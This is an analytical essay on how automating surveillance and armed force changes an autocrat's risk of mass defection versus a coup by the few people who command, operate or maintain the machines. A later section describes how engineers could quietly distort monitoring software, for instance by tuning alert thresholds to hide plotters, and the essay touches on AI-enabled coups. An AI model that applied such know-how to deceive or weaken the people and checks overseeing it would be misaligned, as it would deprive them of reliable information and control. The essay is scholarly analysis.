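# How automating internal security changes a ruler's risk of mass defection and of an insider coup

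## Two ways armed subordinates bring down an autocrat

Internal security is the part of government that controls a country's own population through policing, surveillance and armed force against riots and revolts. In an autocracy it also keeps the ruler in office. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz call a regime autocratic if elections do not determine who leads, or if elected leaders have changed the rules to get rid of their competitors, according to *Paths to Power*, a Majalla essay on their work. Autocrats have always depended on large numbers of armed people for internal security, and those people can bring a ruler down in two ways. Most of them can refuse to fight for him, or a few of them can overthrow him. Machines now do some of the work and may come to do much more, which could change the two dangers in different directions.

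### Why a ruler needs enforcers

A ruler who governs without consent can buy some people's obedience with subsidies, salaries and jobs. But Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, a study of dictatorships since 1946, that no dictatorship can do without repression altogether, and no ruler can repress a country alone. He needs *enforcers*, the soldiers, police officers and militia members who carry out repression in person by making arrests, holding cordons or firing into crowds.

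This dependence gives enforcers leverage. The weapons and organisation that let an army crush the opposition also let it act against the regime, and once a ruler cannot survive without his soldiers, they can demand concessions in return for their help. Svolik's examples include the Honduran military, which won control of its own budget and leadership posts after it brought a president to power in 1954, and the Egyptian military, which has a complex of commercial enterprises. The two sides cannot rely on a contract, because a dictatorship has no independent court to enforce it, and both know that violence will decide any dispute they cannot resolve by talking. Some rulers can limit their reliance on soldiers, but Svolik thinks it may be inescapable for those who face an opposition so large and well organised that only the army could defeat it.

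A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. *Coup-proofing* means taking measures to make a coup less likely to be tried or to succeed. One such measure is *counterbalancing*, or keeping several rival armed forces so that none can seize power unopposed. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took the cruder approach of keeping his army small and underequipped, which also made it less able to protect him.

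### Refusal and removal

In a *mass defection*, so many enforcers refuse orders, desert or fail to act that the ruler can no longer suppress a revolt. In an *insider coup*, people inside the regime who control part of its coercive force remove the ruler. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) treats staging a coup and failing to fend off an uprising as two ways the same army can be disloyal.

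Ben Ali's career in Tunisia includes both an insider coup and a mass defection. In November 1987 he was prime minister, a general who had earlier run the security services. He had doctors declare the ageing president, Habib Bourguiba, unfit for office, and took his place. No protesters had demanded this. In January 2011, after four weeks of protest, Ben Ali fled the country. The army had not defended him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that some scholars think the Tunisian and Egyptian militaries resisted calls for a brutal crackdown because they were relatively professional forces.

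Mass defection is mainly the work of the rank and file and the officers just above them. They may defect simply because they would rather not shoot, without wanting power or having a plan for what comes next. A coup, by contrast, comes from people with a command, an office or access to the ruler. They need not be soldiers. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled a widely used list of coups, count any elite who is part of the state apparatus as a possible perpetrator.

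The two routes differ even more in how many people they require. Suppose a ruler has *n* enforcers and needs *m* of them to hold the capital against the crowd. Mass defection succeeds once more than *n* − *m* of them drop out. If the ruler has 50,000 police and soldiers and needs 30,000 (both figures invented for illustration), more than 20,000 must refuse. A bigger crowd, or crowds in ten cities instead of one, would raise *m* and so lower this threshold. A coup has no threshold of this kind. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz say that it takes only a handful of individuals, while a revolt takes tens of thousands of citizens. The plotters must still hope that everyone else with a gun will stand aside, but they do not have to recruit them.

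Mass defection also happens largely in the open. Soldiers can see the crowd and whether the unit next to them is firing, so refusal can spread without anyone arranging it. The ruler can see it too and has some time to respond. When a crowd of roughly 100,000 turned against Nicolae Ceauşescu at a rally in Bucharest in December 1989, he first promised higher salaries and, when that failed, ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protest spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Coup plotters, by contrast, have to keep their plans secret until they act, because a ruler who learns of the plot will arrest them.

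Coups and revolts differ least clearly in speed. A coup may take months to prepare, but its open phase often lasts only hours. A revolt usually builds over days or weeks, though its last stage can be very quick. In Romania, Ceauşescu was a prisoner within three days. A revolt gives the ruler warning, but perhaps not much time.

In a mass defection many troops are missing, but only a few people may have made that choice. An army can stay in its barracks because thousands of soldiers would refuse to leave, or because one general has told them to stay, and the two look the same from outside. The difference matters for automation because replacing the rank and file with machines still leaves the general in place.

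### When generals remove a ruler during a revolt

Cases are hardest to classify when commanders depose the ruler while crowds are still protesting. In Egypt in 2011, protesters occupied central Cairo for eighteen days, and the army deployed but did not clear them. On 11 February, President Hosni Mubarak resigned, and the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a body of senior generals, took over the government. In Sudan, protests that began in December 2018 led to a sit-in outside the military headquarters in April 2019. Within days, the generals arrested President Omar al-Bashir and announced a military council to replace him. The American military scholar Nathan Toronto coined the word "coupvolution" for the Egyptian case, and others have since applied it to Sudan.

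Such an event is both an insider coup and, at least in part, a mass defection. The protesters could not have removed either president while the army was willing to shoot, and the generals had served both men for years without moving against them.

It is unclear why the generals moved when they did. They may have doubted that their soldiers would obey an order to fire, in which case they staged the coup because they feared a mass defection. Or they may have already wanted the ruler gone and used the crowd as an excuse. (According to many accounts of Egypt, senior officers disliked the prospect of Mubarak's son succeeding him.) The public course of events fits either explanation, and each was probably true of some officers. Replacing soldiers with machines that were certain to fire would remove the generals' first reason for acting but not the second.

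### How autocrats have fallen

Svolik examined all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, a group that excludes those who left through natural death, elections, votes by a ruling body or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Regime insiders removed 205, a little over two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16. Insider coups are still by far the largest category when Svolik excludes leaders who lasted less than a year.

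He calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, whether or not soldiers took part. They include the military officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 and Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, which the Soviet party's Central Committee formally approved. Some of these cases fit the definition of an insider coup given above only loosely, because the winners controlled armed force but did not openly use it.

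Two other counts give a rather different impression. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012 and counted every way of leaving office, including elections, term limits and death. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright counted the collapse of whole regimes.

| Source | What it counts | Share due to coups | Share due to revolt or protest |
|---|---|---|---|
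| Svolik | Leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means, 1946–2008 | 68% | 11%, plus 10% who left under pressure to democratise |
| Kendall-Taylor and Frantz | Leaders who left office in any way, to 2012 | Almost 50% in the 1960s and 70s; under 10% in the last decade covered | 4%, rising to 12% after the Cold War |
| Frantz and colleagues | Regimes that collapsed, 1946–2017 | About a third up to 2000; about 9% from 2001 | 16% up to 2000; 23% from 2001 |

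The rows are not comparable because some count leaders and others count regimes, and a leader can fall while his regime survives. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, distinguish three outcomes when an autocrat loses power: democratically elected leaders take over, a different group sets up a new autocracy, or someone from the same leadership group replaces him and the regime persists. A coup that replaces one general with another from the same group therefore adds to the count of fallen leaders but not to the count of fallen regimes. In Argentina's military dictatorship of 1966 to 1973, coups toppled two of the three leaders. This is one reason coups are so much more prominent in Svolik's figures than in the regime data. Majalla also reports that coups gave rise to 45 percent of the 280 autocratic regimes in the data of Geddes and her colleagues, but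 that figure describes how autocracies begin, not how they end.

The comparison over time is sounder within each of the lower two rows, and the trend is the same, with coups accounting for a smaller share of the falls and mass protest for a larger one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz offer several likely causes. Military regimes, which usually change leaders by coup, made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and under 10 percent by the time they wrote. Western governments began to suspend aid after coups against elected governments, which made coups less rewarding. Social media made it easier for discontented people to find one another. Frantz and colleagues go further and call protest the primary threat to contemporary autocrats, adding that many of the elections that ended autocracies after 2000 took place amid mass protest.

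That is a fair reading of the years 2001 to 2017, with some reservations. The period is short, so each percentage rests on a modest number of collapses, and it ends before the run of coups in West Africa and the Sahel that began in Mali in 2020 and reached Niger in 2023. The percentages also depend on how mixed cases are classified. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz list Mubarak among the dictators unseated by protest, although generals took over from him. A share of nine coups per hundred collapses also does not measure a ruler's chance of facing a coup this year, which depends on how often regimes collapse and how firmly he controls his inner circle. Svolik notes that rulers who have fully monopolised power, such as Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi, tend to fall to something other than their allies (respectively a stroke, a foreign army and an uprising).

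None of these sources reports mass defection as a separate category. The closest category is "popular uprising", but the match is loose because rebels sometimes defeat troops who stayed loyal. The record shows that mass defection and insider coups both still threaten rulers, but not how much safer a ruler would be if his troops could not refuse orders.

### Degrees of automation

"Automated security" could mean anything from a street camera to an army without people. Four steps are worth keeping apart.

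1. **Machines that watch and identify.** Cameras, facial recognition and software that reads messages pick out the regime's opponents. Human enforcers still make the arrests and face the crowds.
2. **Armed machines steered by remote operators.** A person controls the weapon and decides when to fire, but does so from a distance.
3. **Machines that select targets under human authorisation.** Software proposes whom to attack and a person approves, perhaps for many machines at once.
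4. **A force that also maintains and updates itself.** Repair, supply and changes to the software go on without human staff.

The first three steps are *partial automation*, in which machines do much of the coercive work but a small human staff is still indispensable. This staff, the *controllers*, consists of the commanders, operators, engineers and suppliers needed to direct the machines and keep them running. Some of them may live outside the country and not answer to its ruler.

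East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed people for nearly everything it did, including opening letters in post offices. By 1989 it had almost 100,000 regular employees, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020), and by some accounts between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million. Frantz and colleagues argue that a regime no longer needs that much manpower to monitor its citizens, because it can buy the technology and train a small group of officials to use it, often with outside help. They note that the Chinese firm Huawei has deployed surveillance technology in over a dozen authoritarian states. Such a supplier is a controller if the system would stop working without it.

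This contrast with the Stasi makes a saving in staff plausible, but Frantz and colleagues did not measure it. Their index of digital repression combines expert ratings of practices such as social media monitoring, internet filtering and shutdowns, and does not count personnel. They did find that dictatorships which use more digital repression also use more torture and imprisonment. At the first step, then, machines seem to have replaced many watchers and given the remaining enforcers more precise instructions, but people still have to make the arrests and can refuse.

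Only the second and third steps change the job of the enforcer in the street. At the second, an operator can still refuse to fire, though he no longer stands in front of the people he is told to shoot. At the third, one person may be approving the work of many machines, so one refusal may matter more. Real forces will mix the steps, with cameras in every city and armed machines in only a few units, so a ruler's forces may be heavily automated in the capital and barely automated in the provinces.

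The third and fourth steps differ in whether the force can operate without human staff. A force that chooses and attacks targets without human approval could still depend on a few dozen technicians for spare parts and software. Under the definition used here, it would be only partly automated, and those technicians would be among its controllers.

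## The argument that automation exchanges one danger for the other

A ruler who automates part of his security force has fewer people who can refuse him, but he also has a small staff he cannot do without. Several writers have concluded that he thereby swaps one danger for another. Most of them defend only part of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Machines can do work that enforcers now do.
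2. Refusal by the rank and file therefore stops being decisive.
3. The machines still need a small human staff.
4. That staff can turn the machines against the ruler, stop them or withhold them.
5. A small group can conspire more easily than a large one.

Therefore the ruler's main danger moves from the many to the few.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on the task, since reading messages is very different from carrying a struggling man to a van. Premise 5 is also empirical, but it concerns conspiracies in general, so its truth does not depend on what the machines can do. Whether premises 2, 3 and 4 hold depends on how far automation has gone, and premise 4 also depends on how the ruler has divided access to the system. The table shows how well premises 2 and 3 hold at each of the four steps described earlier.

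| Step | Does refusal by the rank and file stop being decisive? | Does the force depend on a small staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines watch and identify | No, because people still make the arrests | No, it still depends on a large one |
| Remote operators steer armed machines | Only if one operator can do the work of several enforcers | Only on the same condition |
| Machines select targets and a person approves | Yes, for the tasks the machines can do | Yes |
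| The force maintains and updates itself | Yes | No |

The argument therefore applies mainly to the third step, and to the second once each operator can run several machines. Before that point the ruler still depends on many people. At the fourth step no human staff remain who could threaten him.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises imply that mass defection matters less and that a small group could act, but showing that this group is the ruler's main danger requires comparing the two risks. In Svolik's count, insiders had already removed about two-thirds of the autocrats who fell by non-constitutional means. If insiders are already a ruler's main danger, automation would not change that. It would reduce the risk of mass defection and perhaps add some engineers and suppliers to the generals he has to worry about.

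### From Roff to Gunitsky and Schneier

In 2016, when most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerned wars between states, Heather Roff asked on the political science blog Duck of Minerva what such weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time, would do for a dictator at home. She drew on the work of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, who hold that a leader stays in power by supplying money and other goods to a "winning coalition", the people whose support he needs. Those who commit violence for the ruler must be rewarded in this way. Roff argued that a ruler who automated the violence could stop paying the people who used to commit it, and could control the rest of the coalition through fear instead of rewards. She expected even governments that could not build such weapons to buy them, openly or on the black market.

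Roff anticipated the objection that leaders always need institutions, which consist of people who want something in return. She answered that nobody has yet seen a system of terror that does not rely on human beings. That seems right, but she appears to overlook the technicians who must keep the weapons working. On the theory she uses, they would belong to the winning coalition and could demand a lot in return.

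A reader's comment under the post described the intermediate case, in which riot-control robots need a lot of remote supervision. The operators could still be fewer than the riot police they replace, and they would work in a few buildings, where digital records would track what they did and a handful of armed loyalists could manage a large number of unarmed staff. The commenter drew the opposite conclusion from premise 3, treating a small, concentrated staff as an advantage to the ruler because it is easy to supervise. Gunitsky and Schneier later treated a small staff as the weak point. Both could be right, because supervision works best when the supervisor understands the work, and an armed loyalist can more easily tell whether an operator is at his desk than whether an engineer has altered the software.

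*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers the same dependence from the public's side. It examines how people might lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces human labour, without any sudden seizure of power. It describes two ways in which security forces restrain a government. The forces can overthrow the government, or stand aside while others do, if it antagonises them or does too much harm to the population it recruits them from. They can also refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole organisations. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken both restraints.

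The exchange argument predicts that refusal declines while the danger of overthrow remains, but from fewer people. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different prediction, mostly because it considers a later stage of automation, when AI systems perform most of the work of government and few human insiders would be left to stage a coup. The paper's claim that AI systems do not form power bases of their own or challenge authority out of conviction also depends on their being "successfully controlled", and the exchange argument is largely about who controls them.

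Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discussed fully autonomous weapons in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". His main concern, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without needing anyone else to cooperate. He raised this as a problem for democracies, though he thinks they also have legitimate defensive uses for such weapons. He added that AI-enabled repression takes far fewer people than the traditional kind, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'* reports.

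Amodei's point leaves open who the handful are. If the ruler is among them and the others obey him, he has escaped the veto that soldiers used to hold. If he is not, the same small number of hands is enough to remove him. (The research group Forethought pursued the second possibility in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups.)

*The AI Autocrat*, published in October 2026 by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, makes the fullest case that automation exposes the ruler to a new danger. It begins with Marina Ovsyannikova, the Russian television editor who ran onto the set of the evening news in March 2022 with an anti-war sign. A couple of years later, Margarita Simonyan, head of the state network RT, said that some of its anchors were generated rather than real people, which means they will not protest as Ovsyannikova did.

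Gunitsky sets out the reasoning in a companion essay, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). Capable subordinates are best placed to overthrow a ruler, so dictators have tended to hire loyal mediocrities and put up with bad government. AI seems to let a ruler escape this trade-off, either by watching his subordinates more closely or by replacing them. But engineers and data scientists have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and sometimes removed them. Gunitsky writes that the ruler still depends on people, but on different ones. He limits the claim to the foreseeable future, and mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him that the systems would soon run themselves.

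Roff and Kulveit and colleagues therefore stress what the ruler gains, and Gunitsky and Schneier stress what he newly risks. They disagree less than this suggests, because the first group mostly asks whether the public could still resist, while the second asks whether the ruler is secure. A ruler could be safe from a popular uprising but in danger from the people who run his computer systems. RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026) comes close to the second group when it concludes that AI "relocates vulnerabilities rather than eliminates them". However, the vulnerabilities it lists are central platforms whose failure would disable a great deal at once, more false alarms, and local officials who manipulate data, rather than conspiracies against the ruler.

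Gunitsky's examples of replacement also come mainly from offices and studios. He reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are ambitions for automating administrative work, and a ruler who achieved them would still need people to confront protesters.

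### How many refusals a ruler could survive

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 alone. In the earlier example, a ruler with 50,000 enforcers needs 30,000 of them to hold the capital, so he falls if more than 20,000 refuse. If machines do the work of 20,000 enforcers, he needs only 10,000 people. If he still keeps all 50,000 on the payroll, more than 40,000 would have to refuse before he fell.

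The ruler may not keep all his soldiers. Automation is attractive partly because it saves money, as Roff pointed out, and a ruler who doubts his soldiers has a further reason to dismiss them. If he cuts the force to 15,000, he falls once more than 5,000 refuse. That is a third of the force, compared with two-fifths before, so automation would have made mass defection slightly easier. He is protected by the margin between the people he has and the people he needs, and machines widen that margin only if he doesn't dismiss the people they replace.

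However, the ruler does not have to replace everyone, only the enforcers who might refuse to fire. Most rulers have some who will fire on any crowd, perhaps because they come from the ruler's own region or sect, or because they expect to hang if he falls. If a ruler has 12,000 of these and needs no more than 12,000 people, he can survive the refusal of every other soldier. So premise 2 could become true well short of full automation.

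All these calculations wrongly treat one enforcer's work as interchangeable with another's. Software that replaces 20,000 people who opened letters and followed suspects does not reduce the number needed to hold a bridge. The ruler has to do the calculation separately for each task he cannot do without, and refusal remains decisive as long as he has too few willing people for even one of them.

### Seeing and enforcing

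*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian 2026) targets this weak spot. Jie Lian, a researcher at Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, accepts that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but he argues that regimes still rely on coercion, and that the henchmen who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. (In logistics, the "last mile" is the final leg of a delivery and usually the hardest to automate.) Lian thus accepts premise 1 of the numbered argument for surveillance but rejects it for coercion, so premise 2 fails.

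Iran is probably the best test so far. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) recount in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* how the government responded to the protests that began in 2022 by installing AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. Women kept defying the code, and the cameras did not prevent the protests of January 2026, when millions of people took to the streets across all 31 provinces. These were the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

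The case shows that people supplied the force that mattered, even though the country had invested in automated surveillance. It does not show that enforcers refused; on this account, the regime survived because enough of them obeyed. The government may have used foreign militias because it doubted some of its own men, or because it was short of numbers. Either way, a large enough refusal would still have been decisive in Iran in 2026, as Lian's objection requires.

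Automated surveillance can even add to the enforcers' work. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about one percent of everyone else, or roughly 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand will be genuine. Someone has to check the alerts, and perhaps visit the people flagged. If the regime insists on human checking, alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive. If the regime acts without checking, it punishes thousands of innocent people and makes enemies of them.

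Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the same scan would produce about 100 false alarms, which any police force could handle. But software may never predict dissent that well, because dissidents are rare and change their habits once they know what the system looks for. They also concede that AI is much better at confirming someone's identity when the police already have a suspect.

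Russian police use it in a similar way. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a pensioner in Astrakhan who wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. The authorities identified him from surveillance footage, and he received three years of restricted freedom. In June 2026, a 15-year-old girl in Stavropol Krai got 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the name "Navalny" on a bus stop, in a district that officers from the police's anti-extremism centre were monitoring. Alexander Bastrykin, who heads Russia's Investigative Committee, claims that his own agency's software can work through terabytes of video and identify hundreds of suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*.

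The two Russian cases fit Lian's description because officers and judges still had work to do, but the cases also suggest a limit to it. When police can identify protesters afterwards, they can let the protest end and arrest people one at a time over the following weeks. An officer who would refuse to fire into a crowd may be willing to arrest a pensioner at home, where he has no wavering comrades beside him. Global Voices adds that a state needs fewer displays of force if citizens know that it can trace them later. Surveillance can therefore make refusal less likely without automating force, by changing what the ruler asks his enforcers to do. This works only while protests stay small enough to wait out, and the Iranian government could not wait out millions of protesters.

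China has gone furthest with this kind of automation. RAND researchers read planning documents, the professional journals of the country's police, paramilitary and intelligence services, and the writings of their training academies. These sources describe platforms that detect corruption, monitor "sensitive" people and their contacts, and flag possible unrest early. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has built the most extensive platforms, which include profiles of the whole population. RAND calls the programme a workaround because it leaves the existing police and paramilitary organisations unchanged. The sources are better evidence of what Chinese officials want from the technology than of how well it works.

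Automation is also changing the desk work of repression. HRIC (2026), the advocacy group Human Rights in China, summarises a disclosure by Anthropic about suspected Chinese state-linked operators. Between December 2025 and August 2026, they used Anthropic's model Claude to draft dossiers and daily situation reports on religious leaders, Tibetan organisations and others. Stasi officers wrote similar documents, but these would have taken them much longer.

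The closest thing to automated enforcement in these cases is an older system, the health codes China used during the pandemic. They coloured each person green, yellow or red, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling or leaving home. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that in 2022 officials in Henan province allegedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Nobody had to arrest the depositors, but a red code stops a traveller only if a guard or a gate enforces it, or if he expects that one will. That November, people protested in several cities despite the codes, and within weeks the government dropped most of its pandemic controls.

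### Robots on the street and on the battlefield

Police in some autocracies have begun to use drones and ground robots. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iranian authorities had flown drones to look for women without headscarves. In China, police drones patrol and broadcast instructions, and officers have taken ground robots on patrol, including a large rolling sphere in Wenzhou and a humanoid in Shenzhen. The sphere's makers say it can carry nets and tear gas. These robot patrols look as much like advertising as policing, and officers walk alongside the robots. There is no well-documented case of an autocracy clearing a hostile crowd with ground robots alone.

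Armed machines have done more in war. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without infantry. Its spokesman said it used dozens of machines at once, including flying drones and ground vehicles, some with machine guns and others for laying or clearing mines. The details come mainly from the brigade.

Operators steered these machines from a distance, so the attack belongs to the second step of automation. It shows that machines can replace infantry in a short assault on a fixed position, though the assault may not have needed fewer people overall, because the machines required operators, planners and technicians. If every robot needs its own operator, a ruler who buys 10,000 robots needs 10,000 operators willing to fire. They may be more willing than soldiers in the street because they are not under attack themselves,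 but their refusal would matter just as much.

Battlefield success is also only a partial guide to how automation would work in internal security. At Lyptsi the attackers knew where the enemy was and could treat anyone they found there as a target. When a ruler faces a crowd in his own capital, bystanders, shopkeepers and his own police are mixed in with the protesters, and he usually wants to govern the place afterwards. But crowds, unlike Russian troops, rarely have the means to jam or shoot down drones.

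To disperse a crowd, it's enough to make staying worse than leaving, and a remotely controlled machine with tear gas can do some of that. The commenter on Roff's post added that robots do not need to protect themselves, so they could use less lethal force and the regime would create fewer martyrs. An arrest requires more. Someone has to pick out one person, restrain him without killing him, search him and take him away, and others then have to interrogate and jail him. Machines can help to choose and find the person, but humans still do the rest and look likely to for some time.

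This seems to favour Lian, but the task machines are closest to taking over is killing, and the order to kill is the one soldiers are most likely to refuse. In the revolts described earlier, the regimes fell when the army would not shoot, or when the generals feared that it wouldn't, rather than when the police stopped making arrests. A ruler prepared to massacre protesters might therefore escape the most dangerous refusal long before he could automate ordinary police work. He would still need people to occupy buildings, guard prisoners and get the country back to work. They could refuse too, but they would be deciding after the protesters had gone home, when a refusal would be much less dangerous to him.

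So premise 1 is true today of much of the work of watching and identifying people, and partly true of battlefield assault. It has barely been tested for crowd control, and it is false for arrest. Premise 2 is not yet true of any autocracy in this evidence. It would become true if a ruler had a machine force that a few loyal operators could turn on a crowd, and a ruler could have such a force without solving the last-mile problem.

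### Watching the enforcers

Refusal could also become less decisive without robots replacing any enforcers. Much disobedience is quiet, as when a unit arrives late or fires over people's heads and its commander claims that the street was blocked. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root out officials who slow-walk, leak or refuse to cooperate. The same methods would presumably work on police officers and soldiers whose vehicles, radios and cameras record what they do. Such monitoring is the first of Gunitsky's two escapes.

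Monitoring of this kind should work best against the first few soldiers who refuse orders, since a ruler cannot punish thousands without other enforcers. Soldiers watch one another before deciding whether to refuse, so a ruler who identifies the waverers in the first hour may prevent a wider refusal.

China has tried something similar on its civil servants. Gunitsky describes a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from over 150 official databases and identified 8,700 officials who seemed to be stealing public money or favouring their relatives. Local governments began to roll the system back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Soldiers whom a ruler needs during a revolt would have at least as much leverage against such a system as those bureaucrats, though the ruler might also fight harder to keep a system that protected his life than one that protected his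 budget.

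## Who could turn, stop or withhold the machines

Premise 4 of the exchange argument is that the small staff behind a machine force can turn it against the ruler, stop it or withhold it. These are different powers, and few people would have all of them. A general may be able to send armed drones to the palace without knowing how to repair one, while a technician may be able to ground the whole fleet but not make it fight for him.

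### Four powers over a machine force

A controller *redirects* the force by making the machines act for himself or for a rival, and *disables* it by stopping them from working. He *distorts* the information the ruler relies on by hiding, delaying or altering it. He *bargains* by demanding something in return for not doing these things, or for staying in his job.

Only redirecting the machines gives the plotters weapons. The other powers can weaken the ruler a great deal, but someone else must take advantage of that. The ruler in the earlier example needed 30,000 enforcers to hold the capital, bought machines to do the work of 20,000 of them and cut his force to 15,000. If someone switches the machines off during a revolt, he has only half the people he needs, even if every one of them obeys. The shutdown is as bad for him as 20,000 soldiers refusing orders at once. A ruler who had kept all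 50,000 enforcers could survive it if enough of them were still willing to fire.

Distortion matters earlier, while the ruler could still arrest the plotters if he knew about them. Bargaining depends on the other powers, because people who make threats must be able to carry them out. It also exposes them. An engineer who threatens to ground the ruler's drones, for example, identifies himself as someone to arrest. Open threats therefore suit people whom the ruler cannot reach or cannot do without.

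### Commanders and operators

Commanders have the authority to give the force its orders. In a human army, an order to storm the palace has to pass through colonels, captains and soldiers, any of whom may refuse. Where machines select targets under human authorisation, it might pass through only a few people. Amodei's worry about too few "fingers on the button", reported by The Decoder, therefore bears on the ruler's own safety. A general who could never have persuaded his brigade to join a coup might be able to order machines to carry it out, provided his order alone is enough. If someone else must approve it, he needs that person's support as well.

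Automation also takes some power away from commanders. A popular general is dangerous partly because his soldiers may follow him even after the ruler has dismissed him. A general who commands machines loses his force once the ruler cancels his access, as long as somebody actually carries out the cancellation. He is also easier to replace, since most armies have plenty of colonels who would like to be generals and a new commander of machines does not have to win over the troops.

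Rulers can probably judge commanders better than they can the other controllers. Many autocrats were officers themselves, and most of the others have spent years watching generals. They may still misread a commander's loyalty, as Bourguiba did when he promoted Ben Ali, who later deposed him. But they understand a commander's work and have some idea of what a suspicious order looks like.

Operators steer the machines or approve their targets, so they can refuse to fire, and some might be able to fire at unauthorized targets. Each can redirect or disable only the machines assigned to him, and probably only until a supervisor notices. An operator acting alone therefore poses little threat to a large force, though he might pose a serious one to a ruler within range.

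Operators who refuse orders together are carrying out a mass defection on a small scale. Suppose that 40 operators each control 50 machines and that the ruler needs 1,500 of the 2,000 machines to hold the capital (all invented figures). If ten operators refuse, he still has exactly enough machines, but an eleventh refusal leaves him short. Software might let him reassign the idle machines to the remaining operators, and then the number of refusals he could survive would depend on how many machines one person can handle. To protect himself, he would want each operator to be able to control more than 50 machines, although this would also let each one do more harm.

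Operators are probably the easiest of the technical staff to replace, since using a machine takes less training than designing one. They are also fairly easy to monitor, because a supervisor can see who has stopped work and the system can record what each operator did. The supervisor will find it harder to tell whether an operator who reports a lost connection is lying.

### The digital praetorians

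Engineers design the machines and their software, update them and keep them running. They include the data scientists who train a recognition system and the technicians who repair the drones. Gunitsky and Schneier's "digital praetorians" belong to this group, and the two writers consider them hard to replace and hard to check.

Gunitsky and Schneier begin with the engineers who maintain an autocrat's surveillance system. These engineers decide what information to pass on to him, how to present it, and which threats the system flags. By adjusting its algorithms, they can also influence what the regime censors and whom the police arrest. Gunitsky and Schneier think the engineers could do all this without the ruler or anyone around him noticing.

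Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a future version of June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the private army Wagner, sent an armed column towards Moscow. Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening, but a later ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted messages, filters camera footage and compiles regional reports into a dashboard. Engineers who had struck a deal with the challenger could help him without fighting, by letting alerts arrive a few hours late or letting a recognition system fail at a convenient moment. The two writers point out that the Praetorian Guard replaced the emperor Nero by abandoning him for a rival, without having to kill him.

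In this scenario the engineers distort what the ruler sees and disable some of his equipment. They do not redirect anything, and the challenger brings his own troops.

Such distortion would be hard to catch because of a trade-off in prediction software that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. Any system that estimates how dangerous someone is needs a threshold above which it labels him risky. A low threshold flags many innocent people and a high one misses real threats, so a regime has to choose which error it would rather tolerate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system scores army officers from 0 to 100 for suspicious conduct, and flags 500 of them at a threshold of 70 but only 60 at a threshold of 85. An engineer who recommends 85 can truthfully say that investigators are wasting their time on false alarms, but if he knows that the plotters score about 80, he has hidden them.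 The ruler couldn't detect his disloyalty from the advice alone, because an honest engineer could recommend the same threshold.

This is a stronger example than a repeat of Prigozhin's march, which he announced on social media. His men occupied a military headquarters in the city of Rostov in front of bystanders with phones. A delayed alert could not have hidden that for long, and a ruler also has provincial officials who will call him when an armed column passes. Distortion looks most useful before a plot becomes public, and against a ruler who has dismissed his human informants because the software seemed better.

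### What Russia's treatment of IT workers shows

Gunitsky and Schneier's evidence that such people are hard to replace comes from Russia. When IT specialists began to leave the country after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin responded with favours rather than threats: conscription deferments and subsidised mortgages for tech workers, and tax exemptions for their firms. When Putin ordered a mobilisation that September, IT workers received full waivers.

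Gunitsky and Schneier argue that even if an AI system needs only a few engineers, a regime has to hold on to the whole pool of talent from which it will draw them, because it cannot know in advance which engineers it will need and cannot train new ones quickly.

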